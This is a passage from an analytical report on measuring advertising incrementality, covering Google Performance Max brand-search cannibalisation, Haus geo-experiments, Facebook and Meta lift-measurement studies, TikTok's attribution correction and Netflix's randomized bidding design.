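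Putting all the channels under one target can also let cheap brand sales hide expensive sales elsewhere. Suppose the target CPA is $30 and brand searches bring in 100 credited sales at $5 each. The campaign can buy nearly 36 other sales at $100 each and still report an average of $30. If none of the brand sales were incremental and all of the others were, each incremental sale would have cost $114.

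In August 2026, according to PPC Land, Google began pushing campaigns with both a target and a limited budget toward that target, even if they had been achieving a lower cost. An advertiser whose campaign got credited sales at $12 each with a target of $30 may now pay more for each one.

Google's Smart Bidding Exploration may counter a drift toward brand searches, because it relaxes the target so the bidder can try searches it would otherwise skip. In June 2026 Google extended it to all Performance Max campaigns without a product feed. PPC Land's *Promotion mode is here* quotes Google's figures from early 2025, when campaigns using the feature had sales from 18% more categories of search and 19% more conversions overall. Those are conversions credited to the ads, and some might have happened anyway, but a wider range of searches should at least include more people who hadn't already chosen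 the advertiser.

### The share of spending on brand searches

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of a typical Performance Max budget goes to brand searches or to past visitors. In *PMax Brand Cannibalisation*, the agency Jude Luxe gives an example in which brand searches take £4,000 of a £10,000 budget, but it invented those figures to illustrate the calculation.

Advertisers can't easily work out the share. Google now reports spending by channel and many, but not all, of the search terms. According to Revvim's vendor guide *What Happens When Performance Max Captures Your Brand Keywords* (2026), advertisers can use the reports to confirm that a campaign appears on brand searches, but not to see what those clicks cost. The nearest benchmark is the estimate by Gleason and colleagues that searches containing a company's name bring in 28% to 36% of Google's search revenue.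 That estimate covers all kinds of search ads, including those bought by rivals.

No public study appears to track the share over time either, so there is no direct evidence that Performance Max moves toward brand searches as it learns. Osmundson writes that AI systems are often just getting better at intercepting people who were already going to buy. Search Engine Land's *Why attribution and impact are no longer the same thing in PPC*, a column by an advertising strategist, suggests that brand search, remarketing and some Performance Max activity look effective because they reach these people. Both claims are plausible given how the bids work, but neither writer offers data.

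Even a rising share might not come from the bidder, because a discount or a YouTube ad could also lead more people to search for the company. The share also depends on the size of the budget. If a company can spend at most $1,000 a month on ads for searches of its own name, those ads could take half of a $2,000 budget but at most a tenth of a $10,000 one. A convincing study would record the share every week in many new campaigns and compare it with the share in campaigns whose bids stayed fixed.

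### What happens when brand searches are excluded

Regional tests are better evidence than search-term reports because they measure the effect on total sales. The main regional tests of Performance Max come from Haus, which sells such tests and so has a commercial reason to conclude that every advertiser should run its own test, though less reason to favor a particular result.

Haus' *Caraway Maximizes PMax via 3-Cell Incrementality Test* describes the best-documented test. The kitchenware company Caraway feared that Performance Max was being credited with purchases that would have happened anyway, so it divided US television market areas into three balanced groups. For three weeks, it ran Performance Max with brand searches in one group, Performance Max without them in another, and no Performance Max in the third. It then compared revenue from its own records, so Google's attribution did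 not affect the result.

Both versions raised revenue, but the one with brand searches brought in 1.95 times as much incremental revenue as the one without. For revenue from new customers, the ratio was 1.75. Google had overstated the results of the version with brand searches by 33%, which implies that about three-quarters of the revenue Google credited to it was incremental. If that is right, Caraway's fear was mostly unfounded.

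The case study gives no margin of error, and a ratio of two small effects can be very imprecise. It also doesn't report whether Caraway had a separate Search campaign targeting its own name. Without such a campaign, excluding brand searches from Performance Max would have left the space above Caraway's free link open to rivals.

Haus also doesn't report how much Caraway spent in each group. Excluding brand searches can shrink a whole campaign if the target stays the same. In the example with the $30 target, the campaign would lose the cheap sales that kept its average cost down, so it would have to stop buying the sales that cost $100 each. Total revenue could then fall even if every brand sale would have happened anyway. The advertiser could avoid this by raising the target when it excludes the brand.

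Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) later pooled the results of Haus customers who had run the same kind of test. It reports that excluding brand searches produced more incremental revenue in exactly half of the tests. The differences were larger in those tests, so excluding brand searches produced 24% more incremental revenue on average. In every test that measured new customers, acquiring them cost 19% to 60% less when brand searches were excluded.

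This fits the theory better than Caraway's result does, but Haus doesn't say how many tests it pooled or how many measured new customers, so "every test" could mean three. Haus also reports that companies with an average order above $238 did better with brand searches included, and suggests that these companies make too few sales to train the bidder without those searches. The cutoff is oddly specific, and Haus may have chosen it after seeing the results.

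The pooled result for new customers also seems to conflict with Caraway's, since Caraway earned more revenue from new customers when it included brand searches. Both can be true if the campaign with brand searches also spent much more. At 1.75 times the revenue and twice the spending, for example, each dollar of revenue from new customers would have cost 14% more. This can't be checked without the spending figures.

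### Tests of brand ads on their own

Haus' *When Is Branded Search Worth the Investment?* (2025) also pooled tests of ordinary text ads on brand searches, outside Performance Max. Incremental sales were 37% of credited sales for brands with strong competition on their names, and 9% for brands with little. At a CPA of $5, the CPIA would be about $14 for the first group and $56 for the second. The 37% is close to the figure from Bing, where about three in eight brand clicks were incremental with a rival present. The 9% is well above Bing's one in 29 without rivals, perhaps because Haus' low-competition group could include brands with one or two rivals. Both sets of results show a larger incremental share when there is more competition, which makes them more believable, although the Bing experiments counted clicks and Haus counted sales.

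Haus used a lenient standard for individual tests, counting a lift as significant if it had more than an 80% chance of being above zero. Even so, only 35% of the brands with little competition showed a significant lift, compared with 82% of those with a lot.

For brands that also sell on Amazon, some of the measured lift came from sales that would otherwise have happened there. Brand ads raised sales on the brand's own site by an average of 3.1% and lowered its Amazon sales by 1.9%. If a brand sold equal amounts in both places, about 60% of the gain on its own site would have come out of its Amazon sales. A test that counted only sales on the brand's own site would therefore overstate the total gain.

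The percentage increase in purchases from brand ads was also 1.7 times as large among new customers as among existing ones. Haus warns that Google may bid more for existing customers because they buy more often and Google's bidding strategies don't account for whether an ad caused the purchase. Frick found this pattern on another platform, but the Haus tests didn't measure bids.

Agencies often argue the opposite, that pausing brand ads does slow damage that a short test misses. Seer Interactive's *Are You Cannibalizing Your Own Branded Search?* cites year-long tests in which free traffic never fully replaced the lost ad clicks, but gives no figures. The median Haus test lasted only 14 days, too short to rule this out. In the minority of Haus tests that kept measuring after the ads changed, the extra period raised the estimated lift by just under 10%, which suggests that most of the short-term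 effect is immediate.

### Google's position

Google says its software already takes some account of incrementality. It describes the data-driven attribution in Performance Max as optimizing for "the most incremental touchpoints". Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* adds that the attribution model is "calibrated based on incrementality signals". Since Smart Bidding optimizes for whatever the attribution model credits, this calibration lets experiments influence bids indirectly.

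Google doesn't say how large the correction is. Data-driven attribution can shift credit from a brand ad to an earlier video ad. If the brand ad was the only ad, Google doesn't describe any rule that would assign part of the sale to the baseline.

Google also reports that campaigns with automated bidding for conversions show higher lift than campaigns with manual bids. This is weak evidence against the idea that automation mainly finds people who would have bought anyway, because Google gives no figures and doesn't say whether the lift was higher per dollar. The advertisers also chose their own bidding methods, so those who chose automation may have had better ads or larger budgets.

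### Cheaper tests and new metrics

Between late 2025 and late 2026, Google made it much easier to measure lift, but the company doesn't describe any of the new tools as setting bids directly.

| Tool | What it measures | Effect on bids |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion Lift | Conversions caused by ads, from an experiment | No direct effect described |
| Meridian GeoX | Effect of ads on sales, from regional experiments | None described; results can inform budgets |
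| Data strength uplift metric | Extra conversions recorded through better tracking | None from the metric itself |
| Branded Searches | Brand searches by people who saw an ad | None |

Conversion Lift is Google's randomized incrementality test. People in the comparison group see whichever ad came next in the auction, according to Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement*. Google also offers a version that compares regions.

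The minimum cost of an incrementality test is now $5,000, down from more than $100,000 in some cases, according to Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025). In October 2026, Google also began letting advertisers set up tests of Search and Performance Max campaigns without a Google representative, according to Schwartz's *Google Ads Conversion Lift Measurement Now Self-Service* (2026). These tests require at least 1,000 observed conversions.

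A test that small can detect only large effects. If two equal groups record 1,000 conversions between them, the standard error of the difference is about 32 conversions. The ads would have to raise conversions by roughly 13% for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, though Google lets advertisers accept less certain results. A test of a whole Performance Max campaign also averages the effect of ads on brand searches with the effect of all its other ads, so it can't show which part is wasteful.

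Google made Meridian GeoX, its free software for running regional experiments on any ad platform, generally available in September 2026. According to *Drive profitable growth with new data and measurement tools* (Malhotra, 2026), advertisers can feed the results into Meridian, Google's marketing mix model. Managers use such models to estimate how much each kind of advertising contributes to total sales and to divide their budgets.

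Malhotra announced the data strength uplift metric in the same post. The metric estimates how many more conversions Google records because the advertiser uses tools such as enhanced conversions, which use the advertiser's customer data to match buyers to ad clicks. If a basic tag would have recorded 100 conversions and the better setup records 105, the metric is 5%. Despite its name, the metric doesn't measure lift, since all five extra buyers might have bought without the ad.

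Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads Data Strength Uplift Metric* that the metric doesn't change how Smart Bidding optimizes. However, the recovered conversions can become part of the data the bidder learns from. This should help with ads that tracking had undercounted, but the recovered conversions include baseline sales as well as incremental ones.

Google's Branded Searches metric counts people who search for a company after seeing its ad. It could help show when a video ad created the demand that a search ad later gets credit for. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Branded Searches conversion measurement*, advertisers can't use the metric as a bidding goal, and Google no longer lists Performance Max among the campaigns eligible for it.

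For now, an advertiser that wants its bids to reflect a lift test mostly has to change the settings itself. Google tells advertisers interested in "incrementality optimization" to speak to their account manager and doesn't describe what it offers, whereas Meta has a public setting for it. Lowering the target of a Performance Max campaign doesn't help much, because it lowers all the bids together.

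Moving brand searches into a separate campaign works better. Suppose a sale earns $200 in gross profit, and tests find that 9% of credited brand sales and 60% of other credited sales are incremental. The advertiser could exclude its brand from Performance Max, set a target cost of at most $120 per credited sale in that campaign, and buy brand searches through a separate campaign with a target of at most $18. Performance Max would still apply a single target to past visitors and people who have never visited the site.

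## Facebook's randomized tests and Meta's incremental attribution

Setting a separate target for each campaign works only if the advertiser knows what share of each campaign's credited sales is incremental, which normally takes an experiment to measure. Experiments lose sales because the comparison group doesn't see the ads, and few advertisers run them for every campaign. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, knows far more about its users than any advertiser does, so it might be able to estimate lift from its ordinary records instead. Researchers have tested this by taking real experiments, ignoring the comparison group, and trying to recover the result from the remaining data.

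Gordon, Zettelmeyer, Bhargava and Chapsky (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, did this with 15 experiments by US advertisers on Facebook. The data covered 500 million user observations and 1.6 billion ad views, according to Rijo (2026) in *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x*. The researchers tried several standard ways of comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't. Exact matching compares people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and gender. Propensity score matching compares people whose records suggest they were equally likely to see the ad. Regression adjustment estimates how each characteristic affects purchases and removes that effect.

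These methods usually overestimated the ads' effect, but sometimes underestimated it by a lot. In a summary, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023) report that in half of the studies, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. Because the errors went in both directions, an advertiser couldn't correct the estimates by dividing them all by the same number.

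### 663 experiments and 5,000 details per person

Fifteen experiments is a small sample, and better data or newer methods might have given better results. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested both possibilities on 663 large Facebook experiments (strictly, 663 pairs of test and comparison groups from 563 experiments) that ran between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.4 million people, a tenth of them in the comparison group.

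The researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each person, including age, number of friends, interests, recent activity, past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the person was to do what the advertiser wanted. They used propensity score matching again, and a newer method called double machine learning. This method trains one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, then checks for a relationship between seeing the ad and buying that neither prediction explains.

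The table gives the median percentage lift, which is lift divided by the baseline.

| Action measured | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The error matters most in the last row. If 1,050 people buy after seeing an ad, a percentage lift of 5% means the ad caused 50 of those purchases. A lift of 24% would mean it caused about 203.

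Both methods usually improved on a simple comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't. Double machine learning removed at least half the error in more than half the cases, but its estimate differed significantly from the experimental result about three-quarters of the time.

Individual estimates can also be very poor even when the median is reasonable. In one group of experiments on final steps, the true percentage lift was about 29% and the median machine learning estimate was 27%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from −44% to 133%. An advertiser who relied on one of them could have concluded that its ads drove customers away or more than doubled sales.

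Moakler works at Meta, and the other two researchers had worked there part-time, so they had unusually good access to the data. Gordon and colleagues doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms could do better with the data available to them.

### How the delivery system selects likely buyers

Facebook doesn't simply give the space to the highest bidder. It ranks ads by a score that combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad. In a campaign for purchases, this creates a difference between people who see the ad and people who don't:

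1. A person has to open Facebook during the campaign to see the ad, which favors active internet users, who also buy more online.
2. Facebook estimates how likely the person is to buy. A higher estimate moves the ad up the ranking.
3. Facebook keeps updating the estimate during the campaign, so a person who starts shopping for the product can become more likely to see the ad.
4. The people who see the ad therefore tend to have a higher baseline than the people who don't.

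An invented example shows how much a small gap in the records can matter. Suppose 2,000 people look identical in the data the platform keeps for later analysis, but 1,000 of them have just begun comparing prices. Without the ad, those 1,000 each have a 7% chance of buying, and the rest have a 1% chance. The delivery system detects some sign of the difference and shows the ad to 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. The ad raises everyone's probability of buying by a tenth.

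About 5% of the people who saw the ad buy, compared with 1.75% of the people who didn't. An analyst who can't tell the two groups apart would estimate a lift of 187%, when the true lift is 10%.

The researchers could not fully solve this with Facebook's own estimate of each person's probability of buying, which is one of the main things the delivery system uses. They had only the estimate from the first time the ad competed for that person's attention, not the later ones that the system used to decide who saw the ad over the following weeks.

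To correct for the selection, a platform would have to record which ads entered each auction, which one won, whether the person scrolled far enough to see it, and what data the system had about the person at that moment. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. Gordon and colleagues therefore see this as a problem more with the data than with the statistical models, and they doubt that a platform could justify the cost of storing all that data.

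The pattern of errors supports this explanation. Both methods were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also more accurate when few people in the comparison group bought anything. When few people would buy without the ad, there are fewer baseline sales that an analyst could mistake for incremental ones.

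More recent tests suggest that automation can skew ads further toward likely buyers. Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) compared Advantage+, Meta's automated campaign type, with manually set up campaigns. Advantage+ had a 2.4% higher ROAS in Meta's own reports, but in head-to-head experiments it brought in 12% less incremental revenue per dollar on the advertiser's own site. It also spent 18% less per day, which should have helped it, since the first dollars of a budget usually earn the most.

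Halfway through these experiments, Advantage+ was 9% ahead. It fell behind later because the manual campaigns had a larger delayed effect. Haus thinks Advantage+ is probably too good at identifying people who already intend to buy. The timing is consistent with that, because an ad that only makes people buy sooner produces an early gain that fades. Still, Advantage+ did better for 42% of brands. It was also not simply moving the budget to existing customers, since 70% of its impact was on new customers, compared with 65% for manual campaigns.

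### Predicting lift from past experiments

Ordinary campaign data can be more useful when a platform has also run many experiments. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) use past experiments to train a model. Each experiment measures how many incremental conversions a campaign produced per dollar (the inverse of CPIA), and the model learns how that result relates to the campaign's ordinary data. It then predicts lift for campaigns that had no comparison group.

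The advertiser chooses some of the clues in advance, such as the budget and the audience. Others are known only after the campaign, such as the conversion rate, the share of the audience that saw the ad, and the number of last-click conversions. A researcher estimating an ad's effect directly would normally avoid these later clues, because the ad influences them. They are acceptable here because the experiments have already measured the effect, and the clues only need to help predict it.

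The data contain 2,226 cases from Meta. Each case is one kind of conversion in one experiment, so an experiment that measured both page views and purchases counts twice. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on cases it hadn't learned from. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (weighted squared errors of the predictions) / (weighted squared deviations from the average)

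More expensive campaigns get more weight. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Model with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| Adding the conversion rate | 0.46 |
| Adding seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
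| Adding the share who saw the ad and other click windows | 0.88 |

The last-click count is by far the most useful clue to incremental conversions, but it is inaccurate when taken at face value. On average, it overstated them by a third. Still, campaigns with more last-click conversions per dollar usually also had more incremental ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The comparison between 0.88 and 0.19 therefore understates how informative last-click counts are. Much of what the model adds is an estimate of how far to discount them.

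The right discount for last-click conversions depends on the industry. An extra 100 last-click conversions were associated with about 76 extra incremental conversions in e-commerce, 63 in retail and 48 in travel. Even without a discount, last-click counts predicted incremental conversions in e-commerce with an R² of 0.90, but in retail and travel they were less accurate than guessing the average.

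Gordon and colleagues think last-click counts are informative on Facebook because people go there to browse. Someone who clicks an ad and buys within a week may well have bought because of the ad. People who use a search engine often already want to buy something, so the researchers warn against assuming that last-click counts would be as informative there. The warning applies most strongly to brand searches.

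The model also improves decisions, though by less than the R² figures suggest. Suppose an advertiser considers a campaign successful if it beats the median campaign of its kind. For final steps such as purchases, an advertiser using the last-click count would have reached a different conclusion from the experiment about 19% of the time, compared with about 12% using the model. Most of the last-click errors made failed campaigns look successful, while the model's errors were split more evenly between false successes and false failures.

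### When the model meets something new

The R² of 0.88 is for campaigns similar to those in the training data. For advertisers not in the training data, R² fell to 0.72. This may be the fairer figure, because a random split can put cases from the same experiment in both the training and test data. Even 0.72 is far better than the 0.17 for raw last-click counts in the same comparison.

The model did worse when a whole category was missing from its training data. These tests used smaller training samples, so the first column is also below 0.88 in every row.

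| Campaigns to predict | Trained on the same category | Trained on other categories |
|---|---|---|
| New-customer campaigns | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Travel advertisers | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Campaigns in 2020, using 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The result for small advertisers comes from only 55 cases. The drop from one year to the next is more worrying, because all the experiments started within about four months of each other. A platform that uses this method has to keep running new experiments.

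Meta's click counts may now need to be raised instead of discounted. In the data from 2019 and 2020, seven-day last-click counts were too high by a third on average. Haus found in 2025 that Meta's seven-day click counts were too low by 15% on average. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two groups of advertisers differ and Haus measured sales on the advertisers' own sites. But Apple's 2021 restrictions on iPhone tracking could explain some of the change, since they would have hidden some purchases from Meta. A model trained on the older data could estimate about 75 incremental sales from 100 credited ones when the true number was closer to 115.

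Training the model also takes many experiments. R² was 0.37 with 50 cases and 0.72 with 400. Only a large platform or measurement company is likely to have enough experiments. Amazon already uses a version of the method to calibrate its attribution, and Gordon and colleagues write that Meta independently developed something similar for a setting called incremental attribution.

### Meta's incremental attribution setting

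Meta apparently announced the setting in August 2024. The Keyword's *Meta will offer a new ad delivery model* quotes Meta's claim that early tests showed an average 20% improvement in incremental conversions. Meta first offered the setting to selected advertisers and extended it to more during 2025. Its ad reports added a column for incremental conversions in April 2025, according to Swipe Insight's *Incremental Attribution feature added to Meta Ads reporting for better conversion insights* (2025).

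Meta's documentation, which Social Media Today quotes, describes models that "predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad" and says the setting optimizes delivery for incremental conversions. The prediction therefore affects who sees the ads as well as what appears in the advertiser's reports. According to Jon Loomer Digital's *New Incremental Attribution Details*, advertisers can choose the setting for campaigns aimed at sales, leads or engagement on a website, as long as the goal is to maximize the number of conversions.

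The figures in the new column are the model's own estimates, so they don't show whether the setting works. According to Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend*, Meta says the setting compares the behavior of people who saw the ads with that of people who didn't. The Facebook experiments showed how misleading that comparison can be when people aren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

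In experiments Haus reported in 2025, Meta's incremental attribution setting beat standard attribution in only 43% of tests. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) updated the comparison. The figures below are the incremental return from campaigns using the new setting divided by the return from campaigns using the standard one, so a figure above 1 favors the new setting.

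| Period | All tests | 80% interval | Brands selling only directly | Brands also selling elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

The recent result is encouraging because Haus compared returns measured by experiment rather than those Meta reported. At the more usual 95% level, its interval widens to roughly 1.04 to 1.53, which still favors the new setting. The earlier result is too uncertain to show that the new setting was ever worse than the standard one.

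The improvement between the two years is less clear. By a rough calculation from the intervals, chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in eleven. The mix of brands running tests also changed. If Haus gave each test equal weight, brands that sell only directly went from about a quarter of the tests to about 70%. With the earlier mix, the recent figure would have been about 1.10 instead of 1.26. Haus acknowledges that the change in mix accounts for part of the improvement.

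Haus doesn't say how many tests it pooled. Some ran both settings at the same time with equal budgets, which is a good design. In other cases, Haus compared a test of the new setting with the same brand's tests of the standard one, so other differences between the tests could affect the ratio. The results are good evidence that the new setting now helps brands that sell only through their own sites, but weak evidence that it helps other brands.

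### What happens when a prediction becomes the target

An auto-bidder that optimizes for predicted lift could learn to exploit errors in the prediction. This risk is an inference from how such systems work, because Gordon and colleagues tested their model only on campaigns that had already finished and didn't train a bidder on it, and Haus compared only the final returns.

The simplest problem, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, would arise even if the model's errors were random. Suppose many groups of people all have a true lift of 1 percentage point, but the model's predictions for them range from 0.5 to 1.5 points. An advertiser that values an incremental sale at $200 would bid between $1 and $3 to show each ad. If the price is $2.50, the advertiser wins only the groups whose predicted lift is above 1.25 points. It then pays $2.50 per ad for lift worth $2, even though the model is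 right on average.

A learning bidder could also change the relationship that the model depends on. Across the Meta experiments, 100 extra last-click conversions for the same spending went with about 69 extra incremental ones. A bidder trained to raise the model's prediction could learn to target people who click ads on their way to a purchase they had already planned. If it found 100 of them, a simple model based on that average would predict about 69 more incremental conversions when the true number was zero. The bidder could learn to do this from its scores alone, without any other information about the model.

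Gordon and colleagues assume that the clues relate to the lift in the same way in other campaigns as in the experiments. That is reasonable when the model only produces reports, but less safe when its output decides who sees the ads, because the training experiments came from campaigns with a different target.

New experiments limit how much a bidder can exploit the model's errors, because the bidder can't choose who goes into a random comparison group. If a campaign had drifted toward people who already planned to buy, an experiment would show a low lift even if the ads got many clicks. Once the platform added that result to the training data, the model would give those clicks less credit. Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms run small experiments continuously in the background, without involving advertisers. How much a bidder could gain from the errors would then depend on whether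 it adapted faster than the experiments could correct the model.

Their model predicts the lift of a whole campaign, but a bidder has to decide about individual people. A campaign prediction can be correct even if the bidder spends most of the money on the half of the audience that the ad influences least. Konitzer proposes extending the method to individuals by giving every audience its own random comparison group and training on all the results. Individual predictions are harder to check, though, because an experiment can't show what the same person would have done both with and without the ad.

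Meta could look for this problem by running experiments on two sets of campaigns, one that optimizes for predicted lift and one that uses standard attribution, and comparing the model's predictions with the measured lift in each. If the predictions were accurate for the standard campaigns but too high for the others, the bidder would probably be choosing impressions for which the model overestimates lift. Haus' recent results suggest that such errors, if they exist, haven't eliminated the benefit for the typical advertiser in its tests, but the results don't show how much of the predicted lift is real.

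## TikTok's correction and bidders trained on experiments

An advertiser that buys ads on other companies' sites can run far fewer experiments than Meta can, but it can still use them to correct the figures credited to its ads. TikTok does this for the ads it buys to attract new users to its own app. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by TikTok staff, describes the method and compares the number of new users credited to ads with the lift measured in experiments.

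They print eight comparisons, from two rounds of experiments on two advertising channels in each of two unnamed markets. The credited number exceeded the measured lift every time, by 179% to 334%. If e is that excess, the share of credited users that the ads did not cause is

C = 1 − lift / credited users = 1 − 1 / (1 + e)

An excess of 200% means the ads got credit for 300 users for every 100 they brought in, so C is 67%. Across the eight comparisons, C ranges from 64% to 77%. By the same formula, it was about 25% for the average last-click count in Facebook's experiments. A high share is plausible for an app as famous as TikTok, because many people who see its ads already know about it and may be about to install it. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for the experiments, but the errors would have to be very large to explain gaps of this size.

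### From a few experiments to a daily correction

The correction works in three steps:

1. Experiments measure the lift from a whole channel. TikTok discards results distorted by low ad delivery, changed settings or other experiments running at the same time. It also adjusts for people whom the ads merely hurried. Someone who joins on Monday instead of Thursday looks like an extra user on Monday, but not by the end of the week.
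2. A fairly simple regression model predicts each channel's lift every day, including days without an experiment. Its inputs are indicators of how fast TikTok is growing without the ads, the calendar, and how heavily the channel is running ads. The growth indicators must not respond directly to changes in the ad budget, or the model would confuse the ads' effect with growth that was happening anyway.
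3. Subtracting the predicted lift from the credited total gives the number of users the ads did not cause. The system divides this number among the channel's campaigns, placements and devices according to a score for each. No campaign can lose more users than it had credit for.

Suppose a channel has two campaigns, one credited with 2,000 new users in a day and the other with 1,000. The model predicts a lift of 1,000 for the channel, which leaves 2,000 users to subtract. If the scores assign 80% of the subtraction to the first campaign and 20% to the second, the first keeps 400 users and the second keeps 600. If they divide it evenly, the first keeps 1,000 and the second keeps none. The channel's total is the same either way, but the ranking of the campaigns reverses. Li and colleagues warn that the scores do not measure each campaign's lift.

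### How well the correction works

Li and colleagues tested the method on 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. They trained it on earlier experiments and used it to predict the results of later ones. The average error was 91% lower than with the credited counts. A machine learning model that judged each device separately, without this calibration, reduced the error by 69%. In the eight printed comparisons, its estimates ranged from 75% too low to 58% too high. The corrected estimates were all within 10% of the measured lift.

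The correction reduced error more in the eight printed comparisons than in the full set, cutting the average from 231% to 5%, a reduction of 98%. In the other comparisons, either the credited counts were less inflated or the correction was less accurate.

Most of the improvement seems to come from having run an experiment at all. The eight comparisons form four pairs, each with an earlier and a later round in the same market and channel. If TikTok had taken the ratio of lift to credited users from the earlier round and applied it to the later one, its estimates would have been off by 10% on average. The model was off by 4.5%, and the credited counts by 222%. Four pairs are not many, but they suggest that an advertiser without a team of data scientists could get most of the benefit by running experiments regularly and applying the ratio from the latest one.

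The 91% figure also doesn't test the division among campaigns, because that division leaves the channel totals unchanged. Li and colleagues checked the division in a single case, when TikTok changed a policy in one channel. The corrected figures moved mainly in that channel and stayed fairly stable in the others. The division therefore doesn't spread a local change across unrelated channels, but it could still penalize the wrong campaigns.

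TikTok's teams used the corrected figures to move budgets and adjust their traffic strategy. The non-incremental share then fell by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues don't give the starting level, but a fall from 70% to 55%, for example, would mean 45 incremental users per 100 credited ones instead of 30. There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed. Spending less could also have lowered the share, because the first dollars of a budget usually bring the most lift. Li and colleagues don't report whether the ads brought in more new users overall.

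People use the correction to set budgets, but Li and colleagues don't describe using it to train an auto-bidder. If the bidders within each channel still learn from users credited to ads, they can keep favoring people who were about to join anyway, even while TikTok moves money to the channels where this happens least.

### Netflix's design for partly random bids

Lewis and Wong, researchers at Netflix, proposed bidding the gross profit on a sale (margin times sale value) times the lift, and they also describe how to estimate that lift from experiments. Their estimate adds up the effects of an ad's characteristics, such as its size, its content and the site it appears on. The sum is quick to compute, which matters because the bidder may have less than 10 milliseconds.

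Because bidders choose who sees the ads, ordinary records usually make the ads look too effective, as in Facebook's experiments, but can also make them look less effective than they are. Many bidders stop showing ads to people who have just bought, so buyers may see fewer ads than people who are still undecided. A model that compares daily totals could then produce an estimate that ads reduce sales.

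Lewis and Wong solve this by letting chance decide whether the system submits some of its bids. The auctions with a bid and the auctions without one then involve the same kinds of people, apart from luck. In the simplest case,

lift per ad = difference in purchases / difference in ads shown

Suppose there are 2 million auctions, each for a different person, and the system bids in a random half of them. It wins a fifth of those and shows 200,000 ads. If 10,100 people in the bidding half buy something and 10,000 in the other half do, each ad raised the chance of a purchase by an average of 100 / 200,000, or 0.05 percentage points.

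An advertiser could instead assign each person permanently to see ads or not, as most incrementality tests do. Lewis and Wong prefer to randomize each bid because the first ad can change what a person does next. The bidder reacts to that change, so its later bids for the two groups are no longer comparable. Randomizing bids also helps separate the effect of a type of ad from the kind of person who tends to see it. However, it works poorly when each person comes up in many auctions before buying. The random draws then average out, so everyone sees a similar number of ads and little difference is left to measure.

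The main drawback is noise. In the example, the difference of 100 purchases has a standard error of about 142, so even 2 million auctions are too few to tell whether the ads had any effect. Four-fifths of the people in the bidding half never saw the ad, but their purchases still add noise. Lewis and Wong reduce the noise by giving more weight to auctions the system was likely to win.

Random bids also cost money, because the system skips some ads that are probably worth buying and buys others that probably aren't. To limit this cost, Lewis and Wong vary the bids most where the model's estimates are least certain. They train 10 or 20 versions of the model on differently weighted data and pick one at random for each bid. The bids barely vary where the versions agree. But if every version bids enough to win, the system gets no data on what happens without the ad, so it must sometimes bid zero.

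Noisy estimates can still produce erratic bids, so Lewis and Wong start from an ordinary predictive model and move toward the experimental estimates as evidence accumulates. In their simulation, the result was close to the ordinary model with 4,000 observations and close to the experimental one with 400,000. This is a sensible compromise for a company as large as Netflix, but a small advertiser's bidder would keep much of the bias that the experiments are supposed to remove.

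An advertiser that can't build its own bidder could change the data it gives an existing one. Lewis and Wong suggest reporting only the share of each sale that the ads caused. In the earlier invented example, a sale earned $200, and the ads caused 1% of sales to brand searchers, 25% to past visitors and 80% to strangers. The advertiser would report these sales as worth $2, $50 and $160. An ordinary auto-bidder that multiplies those values by the groups' buying rates of 10%, 4% and 1% would offer 20 cents, $2.00 and $1.60 per click. These are the lift-based bids that no single CPA target could produce. Xu and colleagues proposed the same kind of partial credit for contracts with bidding firms, but here the advertiser needs only reasonably accurate shares and a bidder that accepts sale values.

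Lewis and Wong's paper contains no results from live campaigns, and Netflix doesn't appear to have published any since. Later work on learning lift while bidding is mostly theoretical:

- *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards* (2022) treats a series of bids for one user as a reinforcement learning problem, and describes the online learning of lift for bidding as previously unstudied.
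- Wen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad*, prove that a bidder can learn an ad's lift faster in second-price auctions than in comparable first-price ones, because the price the winner pays carries extra information.
- *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026) covers the harder case in which the bidder must learn both the lift and the competing bids while staying within a budget.

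### Live tests in Japan and at LinkedIn

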